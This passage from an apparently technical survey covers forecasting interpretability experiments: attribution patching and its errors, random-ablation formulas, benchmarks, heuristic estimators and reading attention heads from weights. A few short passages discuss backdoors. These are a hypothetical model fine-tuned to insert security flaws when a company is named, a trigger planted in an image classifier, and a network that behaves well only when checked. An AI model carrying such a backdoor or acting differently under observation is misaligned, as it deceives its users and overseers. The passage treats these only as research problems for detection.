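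Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate how often a word appeared in the training data from how well the linear formulas work. They didn't use the counts from one model to forecast causality in another. When they trained the statistical model on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo-7B, the figures were 49% and 41%. Individual estimates could be far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

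The link between counts and linear formulas seems to be similar in two models with different training data, which is encouraging for forecasts from one model to another. But the thresholds differ by a factor of four across only three models, all small by present standards. The training data for most current models is secret, so a forecaster would have to count in a public collection of web text and hope that the proportions are similar. Those counts may be accurate enough to separate common relations, such as capitals, from rare ones, such as constellations.

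The results also don't directly show how well probing will work. A trained probe can rely on any direction that fits its labels, including one the model never uses, so it may be accurate for rare facts too. Counts should be more useful for forecasting whether an edit based on a linear formula will work, since Merullo and colleagues measured the success of such edits.

### When another model is a good guide

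The result of steering towards concept c in model m has roughly three parts:

effect(c, m) = a(c) + b(m) + e(c, m)

Here a(c) is how steerable the concept is in general, b(m) is how strongly the model responds to steering in general, and e(c, m) is the effect specific to that concept in that model. a(c) can be estimated from another model and b(m) from a few runs on the target, but neither source gives much information about e(c, m). Billa's correlations between models suggest that e(c, m) is small for everyday concepts in ordinary models. This may be because developers train on much the same web text, so every model sees the same facts often and forms similar representations of them.

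A forecast is much easier to transfer between models than a vector. Two models may store "Europe" along different directions, and Li and colleagues had to learn a mapping between activations before a larger Llama model could make good use of a smaller one's vectors. A forecast about "Europe" needs no mapping, because the concept has the same name in every model. This only helps with experiments that can be described by a concept, because an attention head or a sparse autoencoder feature has no obvious counterpart in another model.

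Transfer should fail when the target has learned something that the other model hasn't. Suppose someone fine-tunes a copy of Llama to insert a security flaw whenever a user mentions a certain company. Gemma wasn't trained on that data, so measurements on Gemma would show no link between the company's name and security flaws. Measurements on the original Llama would be just as misleading, even though it is almost identical to the target. Counts from the pretraining data wouldn't help either, because the planted behaviour comes from documents added later. The thresholds from Merullo and colleagues may not apply to those documents, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far fewer examples than pretraining requires.

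The best stand-in for such a target would be another model fine-tuned on the same documents. Researchers who plant a behaviour can easily make one, and could test how much better it forecasts the target's results than an ordinary model does. But when researchers suspect that a model has a hidden behaviour and don't know where it came from, they have no way to choose the right stand-in.

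## Estimating ablations and patches from a few runs

When nobody knows where a behaviour came from, the target is the only model certain to have it. A researcher can still save work by running the target a few times and using those runs to estimate the results of other experiments. Attribution patching estimates the effects of millions of patches from three passes through the network. Other methods run a random sample of ablations and fit a formula to the results. These methods meet only the "not this run" standard because, unlike forecasts from the weights alone, they require running the target.

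### One gradient for every patch

Take the Paris and Rome patch again, with the logit difference between "France" and "Italy" as the metric. Let a be one component's activation, such as the output of one head at one token, and let m(a) be the logit difference once the later layers have responded to it. The patch replaces the activation from the Paris run, a_P, with the one from the Rome run, a_R:

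effect = m(a_R) − m(a_P)

The gradient ∇m(a_P) contains one slope for each number in the activation, which is how fast the logit difference rises when that number rises slightly. If m is roughly a straight line between the two activations, then

effect ≈ (a_R − a_P) · ∇m(a_P)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose the patch changes a two-entry activation from (1, 4) to (3, 3), and the slopes are 0.5 and 2. The estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 2 = −1, so the patch should lower the logit difference by 1.

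In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda explains why three passes cover every component. A forward pass on the Paris prompt computes a_P for all of them, and a forward pass on the Rome prompt computes a_R. A backward pass then starts from the logit difference and works back through the layers, using the gradients at layer 11 to calculate those at layer 10, and so on until it has a gradient for every activation in the network. Developers use the same procedure in training to work out how to adjust the weights. After the three passes, each estimate takes only a few multiplications.

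A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each one separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much computation. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives a much larger example, which involves patching MLP neurons, the individual numbers an MLP computes between its two matrices. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model from 2022, has about 2.7 billion of them to patch on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. At a thousand forward passes per second, this would take a month for a single pair of prompts.

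### Where the straight line fails

ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the metric is ReLU(a − 1) and the patch moves a from 0.5 to 3. The metric rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. The slope at 0.5 is 0, so the estimate is 2.5 × 0 = 0. A patch in the opposite direction starts at 3, where the slope is 1. The estimate is then −2.5 and the true effect is −2, so the error is 0.5 instead of 2.

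*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a known failure and integrated gradients as a response to it. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the whole path from the old activation to the new one. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first fifth of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, which is exact. In practice, researchers average the slope at a few points. But if the path changes only one component's activation, it would be simpler to run the real patch, which takes one forward pass, than to run a forward and backward pass for each point.

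Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, that key's weight is a sigmoid function of its score relative to the others. At a relative score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. A patch that lowers the score to −6 removes nearly all of that weight, but the straight-line estimate is a drop of only 0.03.

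They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two more forward passes. The fix removed many of the cases where the estimate had missed an important attention component in Pythia-12B, tested with one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China.

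Gradient estimates can also fail when effects nearly cancel. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 1.0 and its indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To deal with this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer involved in the cancellation reveals the hidden effect. In one test, this corrected the estimates for three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total for one and 12.2 times for another, as expected if direct and indirect effects partly cancel. The third had no direct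 effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The method with both repairs is called AtP*. Neither repair addresses the problem that large changes are generally less linear than small ones. Nanda found the estimate without these repairs decent for the outputs of single heads and bad for the whole residual stream.

### Estimate first, then patch

Kramár and colleagues rank all components by estimated effect and then run the real patch on each, starting from the top. This corrects any overestimates among the components they patch, but they may never patch a component with a large effect and a tiny estimate. To check for such cases, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could plausibly be.

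Because they use the estimates only for ranking, they don't report how close the estimated sizes are to the measured ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measure this for attention heads. Their error score takes the five components with the largest true effects, averages the size of the errors and divides by the range of true effects. They also test a correction based on curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes:

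effect ≈ δ · ∇m + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The five-step version splits the patch into five equal parts and corrects each one. These are some of the errors in per cent:

| Target | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
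| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Greater-Than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The errors on factual recall are large, and the correction barely reduces them. Integrated gradients leaves an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the five-step correction, and the two methods agree to within half a point on Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both methods should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so coarse steps alone are unlikely to explain why their errors are so similar. The estimated and measured effects may not be quite the same quantity in this task, in which case the table overstates the error of attribution patching.

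Estimates can rank heads well and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. The highest Kendall correlation between estimated and true rankings that Zhang and Wang report is 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, so the estimate puts two randomly chosen heads in the right order about 86% of the time. The lowest is 0.35, for Pythia-410M, which corresponds to about 68%. Individual heads can still be far out of place. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but its estimate is 4.4 times too small and ranks it 27th, so running the real patch on only the top 20 heads by estimate would have missed it.

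Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their warning score therefore divides the network's curvature term by the first estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, which included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. By these figures, about 3% of the unflagged estimates were off by more than half, compared with about 16% of all estimates.

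The correction itself is harder to justify. Zhang and Wang count one forward and two backward passes per head for the one-step version. Actually patching the head takes one forward pass and has no error. The correction takes less compute than integrated gradients, which they compare it with, but that is a weak reason to use either one on a single head.

### Correcting the estimates with a few real patches

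In a later paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use real patches to correct the estimates. They observe that errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. If the estimates for a few dozen randomly chosen neurons are mostly slightly too low, the others are probably too low as well. They patch a small sample that includes neurons with both large and small estimates, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining runs for real patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

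On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this correction used 256 real patches per layer. It gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The correction depends on which neurons are sampled. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction nearly doubled the error on two of three tasks.

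The estimates for individual neurons were already good without the correction. After correction, the errors added up to about 1% of the sum of all effects, compared with perhaps 1.6% without it on the worst task. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction would matter most to someone who needs the sizes of many small effects.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can measure them on some prompts and correct the estimates on others. In two Qwen models, this correction reduced the error in heads' average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, without running any real patches on the new prompts. Zhang and colleagues project that, in the settings where the correction helps, it saves more computation than the initial measurements require after 500 to 2,700 prompts. However, the correction increased the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers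 had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts weren't typical.

Learning from past results this way takes much less compute than fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight copy of the target, as Li and colleagues did, because the predictor only has to learn the error of a formula that is already roughly right. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same patches.

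### Two gates

An estimate can be exactly right for every component and still be wrong about removing two of them. Take the earlier case of two heads that carry "Paris" to the end of the prompt. Call them A and B, and let each output 1 normally and 0 when ablated. If either head is enough, the network works like an OR gate and outputs A + B − AB. If it needs both, it works like an AND gate and outputs AB. With both heads on, either network outputs 1, and ablations change the output as follows:

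| Network | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of the two effects | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| AND gate | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Attribution patching correctly predicts all four single ablations. In the OR gate, the slope with respect to A is 1 − B = 0, and in the AND gate it is B = 1. But adding the single effects predicts that removing both heads leaves the OR gate's output unchanged and reduces the AND gate's output by twice the actual amount.

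A different use of integrated gradients correctly predicts the effect of removing both heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes the version now common in circuit research, which moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other and averages the gradients along the way. This scores every component at once, so the entire network needs only a few passes. If A and B fall from 1 to 0 together, the slope with respect to each averages ½ in both gates. Each head therefore gets an estimated effect of −½, and the sum is −1, which is correct for removing both. But −½ is wrong for removing either head alone, since the true effect is 0 in the OR gate and −1 in the AND gate.

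So no single list of scores can be best for every experiment. The right method depends on whether the experiment removes one component or many, which matters when reading this field's benchmarks.

### What the benchmarks reward

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, is the closest thing to a standard test. In one of its two tracks, a method scores the parts of a network by their importance for a task. The evaluation then uses these scores to build circuits of various sizes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one of the track's metrics as how closely the circuits' behaviour resembles the full model's across those sizes.

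This is an experiment on many components at once. In the OR gate, a method that scores each head by its individual effect gives both heads 0 and leaves both out, which breaks the circuit. The method that gives each head −½ keeps both.

Recent progress has come from better propagation rules and from combining scores. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a signal that passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules, keeping the total the same from one layer to the next. It needs only one backward pass. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later tested this method on MIB with Llama 3.1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both did particularly well in a public competition based on MIB.

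A method can rank high on MIB and still predict the effects of individual patches poorly. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method aimed at this kind of circuit evaluation, and found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating single heads' effects on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. They note that this doesn't count against GIM for its intended purpose. A forecasting benchmark would have to score predicted effect sizes separately for single and joint interventions. Researchers could do this with the measurements they already make.

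### Fitting a formula to random ablations

A more direct way to predict joint ablations is to run some. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switch off a random subset of a network's components, record the output on one example, and repeat this thousands of times. They then fit a linear formula:

output ≈ b + w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + ... + w_N k_N

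Here kᵢ is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off, and the weight wᵢ is that component's estimated contribution. The formula forecasts the result for any subset of components, including subsets that nobody has tried.

Most of their tests are on image classifiers. In a small network with 2,306 components, they ran 50,000 ablations, each switching off 10% of the components. The forecasts for new subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.74 with the measured outputs. The correlation fell to 0.68 when they switched off 15%. In a larger network with 22,720 components, they used 100,000 ablations of 5% each and got a correlation of 0.65. The best alternative there, adding up the effects of single ablations, reached 0.34.

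A correlation of 0.65 means the formula accounts for about 42% of the variation. The method also takes far more than a few runs. Ablating each component of the small network once takes 2,306 runs, and Shah and colleagues used more than 20 times as many, although they report that their method still beats the alternatives with two to five times fewer runs than they used. The formula is worth this many runs only to someone who wants predictions for many different subsets of components on the same example.

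Suppose each of a gate's two heads is off in 5% of runs, independently of the other. The best linear formula then accounts for 97% of the variation in the AND gate's output but only 10% in the OR gate's. The OR gate's output changes only when both heads are off, which happens in one run in 400. For that case, the fitted formula predicts an output of 0.90, while the true output is 0. Such a predictor could score well overall and still fail badly on backup components.

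Removing more components at once would reveal the backups. If each head is off in half of the runs, the formula accounts for two-thirds of the variation in either gate, and a model that allows for interactions could learn both exactly. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) applies such a model, made of decision trees, to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each experiment covers only the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, which keeps much more of the network intact than switching off heads everywhere.

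They measured the accuracy of the ablated model on history questions and used the fitted trees to choose which heads to remove. The resulting models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with a linear formula. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the effects in the last three layers than in the first three, so linear forecasts should be less reliable near the end of the network.

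Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, instead leave out interactions between heads to save runs. They ablate random sets of heads, measure accuracy on a task and fit a linear formula in a way that pushes most weights to zero. They assume that only a few heads matter much for a given skill and that their effects roughly add up. If so, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total number of heads.

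This method finds important heads about as well as testing heads one by one, with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. When Bair and colleagues then ablated the selected heads, removing as few as five lowered performance on the relevant task by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. The result supports using the method to find heads to test. It is weaker evidence that the formula would accurately forecast the effect of ablating an arbitrary set, and the method could easily miss a head with a good backup.

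### When the network compensates

Real networks contain such backups. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that later components can change their behaviour to compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair. Kramár and colleagues note that this makes the measured effect of a patch smaller than the component's direct contribution to the output. For the two neurons with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, the rest of the network offset about 81% and 92% of the direct effect, if the direct and total effects had the same sign. This much compensation is unusual, since the median ratio among neurons with a direct path to the output was 0.77.

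Self-repair doesn't necessarily make an experiment's result harder to forecast, since the result includes the repair. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference and a later head always restores three-quarters of any loss. The gradient includes this response, because the later head compensates proportionally for even a tiny reduction in the first head's output. The slope is therefore 0.25, and the estimated effect of removing the first head is 0.25 × −2 = −0.5, which is correct.

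The forecast fails if the backup has a threshold. Let a be the first head's output, and suppose the backup adds nothing until a drops below 1.5 and then fills the gap:

m(a) = a + ReLU(1.5 − a)

Removing the first head takes a from 2 to 0 and the logit difference from 2 to 1.5, so the true effect is again −0.5. But at a = 2 the backup is inactive and the slope is 1, so attribution patching predicts −2, four times the true effect. This is the ReLU problem again, except that here the flat region is in the backup's response, so the gradient misses the backup's compensation and the estimate is too large.

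Running the real patch corrects the forecast but can mislead the researcher about the head, because the measured effect of −0.5, though accurate, leaves out most of what the head does in the intact network. Removing the backup alone has no effect, so a search based on single ablations would rank it last. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small, the name mover whose removal did so little damage, may be a real example of a head whose measured effect understates its role.

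Researchers can calculate direct effects for all components with little computation, and a large direct effect with a small total effect is a useful sign that other components are compensating. But as Kramár and colleagues point out, a component that works only through later ones has no direct effect, and this is true of every component at token positions before the last. The only way to find backups among such components is to remove several together.

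### From patching to editing

A researcher who could perfectly forecast the effect of a patch might still not know where to change the network. In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared the places where editing a model worked with those identified as important for a fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Bair and colleagues summarise the result as showing that editing the weights at the identified place is not always the most effective way to change the behaviour.

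Patching measures the effect of replacing one particular vector with another, while someone editing the weights can search for whichever new vector works best. Suppose a head's output is the same in the Paris and Rome runs. Patching it does nothing, but someone could still edit its weights so that it adds "Italy" to the residual stream. A patching effect of zero therefore doesn't rule out a successful edit, and a large effect doesn't guarantee that an edit at the same place will leave other facts unchanged.

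Forecasts of ablations have been more useful for choosing edits when the edits are also ablations. Shah and colleagues used their fitted formulas to find components that mattered much more for one class of images than for others. Switching off eight of the 22,720 components in the larger network lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy. The edit here is the same kind of intervention that the formulas were fitted to predict, so this result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues.

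In another test, Shah and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour by adding a blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in a network's training data. Adding this trigger to test images then lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. The researchers used their formulas to choose 25 components to remove, which raised accuracy on images with the trigger to 84%. The choice required ten pairs of images with and without the blue square, so they had to know the trigger already.

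## Forecasting from the weights alone

A predictor with the target network's weights, the prompts and the details of an intervention has all the information it needs to compute the result. It can still save work if a shorter calculation gives the exact or approximate answer.

### Uncertainty about arithmetic

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for not knowing what a computer with a known program will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which nobody present has worked out. The second is logical uncertainty, and people can reduce it by thinking longer, without new observations.

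Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the patch does produce "Italy". This follows from arithmetic alone, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of "Italy" as of 1 + 1 = 2. A forecast of 70% would be inconsistent, but a practical predictor has to be able to make one.

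Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a different standard based on a market. A share in each claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for that claim. The prices are acceptable if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. (Polynomial time means, roughly, that the computing time stays manageable as the problem grows.) They construct an algorithm that meets this standard. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm eventually gives a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is 7".

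By the same logic, a predictor that can't tell two patches apart without running them should use the share of similar patches that change the answer as its forecast for both. The table of locations that did so well on Li and colleagues' patches forecasts this way. The algorithm itself isn't useful for a real network, because it uses computation inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

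### An ablation worked out by hand

For a simple enough network, a shorter calculation exists. Take one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

Here wᵢ contains the input weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its output weight. Each entry of x is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. How much does the average output fall if a researcher sets neuron i to zero?

The sum wᵢ · x is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to ‖wᵢ‖, the length of the weight vector. ReLU turns the negative half into zeros, which leaves an average of ‖wᵢ‖/√(2π). Removing the neuron therefore lowers the average output by

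aᵢ‖wᵢ‖ / √(2π)

If aᵢ = 2 and ‖wᵢ‖ = 3, the fall is 6/2.507 = 2.39. This calculation is exact and doesn't require running the network. Measuring the same effect with a standard error of 1% would take about 21,400 random inputs.

Other ablations of this network are just as easy to predict. Replacing any neuron's activation with its mean leaves the average output unchanged, because the output is a plain sum. For the same reason, the average effect of removing several neurons is the sum of their separate average effects.

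But the formula gives only the average effect. On a particular input x, removing the neuron lowers the output by aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x), which is 0 for half of all inputs and averages 4.79 for the other half. The predictor must compute wᵢ · x to know which half x is in, and that means running the neuron. Otherwise, it can only give a 50% chance that removing the neuron has no effect.

### What depth and real text change

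Suppose two such neurons, h₁ and h₂, have weight vectors of length 1 and feed a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). If the vectors are perpendicular, removing h₁ lowers the second-layer neuron's average output by 0.17. If they point in opposite directions, removing h₁ lowers it by 0.08, because h₁ and h₂ are never active on the same input and so their outputs never add together to pass the threshold. A formula that uses only the lengths gives the same prediction in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

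The predictor can read the angle between two neurons' weight vectors from the weights, so a single pair is manageable. But a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8 million pairs and 11 billion triples. The triples matter because activations are no longer normally distributed after the first ReLU, so averages and pairwise correlations don't fully describe them.

Real text adds a different problem. Suppose a neuron responds only to mentions of Rome. The average effect of removing it depends on how many of the researcher's prompts mention Rome, which has to be measured because it can't be worked out from the weights. This uncertainty is like the unseen coin toss. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment, makes the same point in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* about how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships.

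The proposed solution uses sample inputs only to learn how the inputs are distributed. If they come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the predictor can estimate the mean from the samples, then use that estimate and the weights to calculate the network's average output. The error shrinks at the same rate as when the samples are run through the network, but it starts out smaller. Such a forecast would also meet the "no run at all" standard, since the network never processes the samples. Ordinary text is much harder to describe than a normal distribution, and the post presents this part of the programme as work still to do.

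### Assuming that things are unrelated

A predictor can't examine 11 billion triples for every layer, so it needs a default for the ones it ignores. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

The rule applies when nothing is known about how A and B are related, and anyone who finds a connection can revise the estimate.

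The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs. Correcting for known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises the estimate by about 30%. Nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the corrected estimate seems to agree with the numerical data.

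The same reasoning can fail completely. The only primes x and x + 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the reasoning again gives N/(ln N)² pairs, and it implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues stress that the stated probability accounts only for bad luck, not for the chance that someone will notice a connection. Similarly, assuming independence implies that the two neurons with opposite weight vectors are both active on a quarter of inputs, but they are never active together. Anyone forecasting an ablation this way would need a separate estimate of how often the method overlooks something important.

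Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, a proof that a quantity can't be negative should rule out a negative estimate, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also don't expect every valid argument to improve the estimate, since an argument that accounts for only some of the connections can make it worse.

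*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Attribution patching doesn't meet this requirement when its errors recur across prompts.

### Averages without samples

The best results so far are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) extends the hand calculation to several layers. Its algorithm takes the weights of a particular MLP and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running any input through it.

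The algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the third and higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. It calculates the effect of each weight matrix exactly and approximates the effect of each nonlinear function. It tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K, and for wide networks the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

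Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary sampling on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the better versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less on networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers and K = 4, they did worse than sampling. The method saves arithmetic but not yet time, because minor steps in the current code take up most of the running time.

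The method does especially well on rare events. To test this, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, the typical error was below 30% even for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling would almost always miss such an event, and at these probabilities it does worse than guessing zero.

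Wu and colleagues didn't try to forecast ablations, but their method could be used to do so. Removing a neuron is the same as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the difference between an estimate with the neuron and one without it gives the average effect. Since the estimates are differentiable, a single backward pass could approximate the effect of removing each neuron on its own, as attribution patching does for activations. But the forecasts might not be accurate enough, because a single neuron in a wide random network has only a small effect, which a small error in either estimate could swamp.

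According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the Alignment Research Center has also extended its methods beyond MLPs to several other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. It has since started a public contest to improve the MLP estimates.

### From random to trained networks

The guarantees no longer apply once training has made the weights far from random. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, which they suspect is because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are partly trained. Size may be a smaller obstacle, since they conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. Llama-3.1-8B has the same ratio as their easiest test (32/4,096), but it also has attention, which their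 method doesn't handle.

For trained networks, the plan is to give the estimator an explanation of the network's structure along with the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how much this could help. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions are not independent and always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

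The group's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate averages at least as well as sampling does in the same time. This explanation would not be much longer than the network's weights, but it may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the group admits it can't define precisely. In one example, an algorithm starts with an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, then checks 100 inputs and finds that the network returns 1 on all of them. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it has found no structural reason for the unchecked inputs to behave like the checked ones.

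This rule seems perverse unless the network might have learned to behave well whenever someone is checking, which is the case the group worries about. It also excludes past results on the same target, the evidence that worked best in other forecasting studies. Someone who only wants to know which heads to ablate first has little reason to give up that evidence.

The structure in a network's weights could also be hidden. According to the Alignment Research Center's account of its research, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights in this way, no efficient method could learn more from them than from running the network. The group therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, which means a predictor would need the training history as well as the finished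 weights. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble weights so thoroughly, so this is a problem for guarantees more than for everyday forecasts. A bigger concern for now is that, by the same account, the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

### Reading a head's job from its weights

Researchers have made more progress with trained networks by asking the narrower question of what an individual attention head does. A head's weights combine into two matrices. The query-key matrix determines how strongly one position attends to another, and the output-value matrix determines what the head adds to the residual stream once it attends there.

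Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, translate the second matrix into words:

M = E W U

E contains the vector for each token in the vocabulary, W is the output-value matrix, and U is the network's output matrix. The entry of M for "France" and "Paris" is how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France". To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, Elhelo and Geva take a list of countries and count how often the right capital has one of the 10 highest scores in the country's row (the 25 highest for Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary). A head counts as performing the task if the right capital makes this cutoff for at least 15% of the countries.

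Calculating a row of M is like running one head on a bare token vector. A head in a later layer never receives such an input, because earlier layers have already added to the vector. The method therefore meets the strictest standard for not running the network, though narrowly. It also identifies the head by number, which general knowledge of the field can't do.

The researchers checked these readings against the heads' behaviour for 20 relations in six models. They gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at which tokens each head promoted. In Llama-3.1-8B, the readings correlated with the heads' actual output at 0.85 for countries and capitals and 0.95 for copying names. For naming a word's last letter, the correlation was only 0.36, but it rose to 0.67 when the researchers made the heads attend only to the word itself.

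The second check was an ablation. They set the heads with the highest scores for a relation to zero, up to 150 of them in Pythia-12B, which has 1,440 heads. They then measured accuracy on that relation and on control tasks involving other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia-12B, in per cent:

| Relation | Intact model | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, selected heads removed |
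|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 | 90 |
| Year to following year | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83 | 79 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92 | 63 |
| Word to first letter | 91 | 34 | 87 | 91 | 74 |
| Object to category | 78 | 39 | 68 | 90 | 87 |
| Copying | 100 | 68 | 100 | 95 | 88 |

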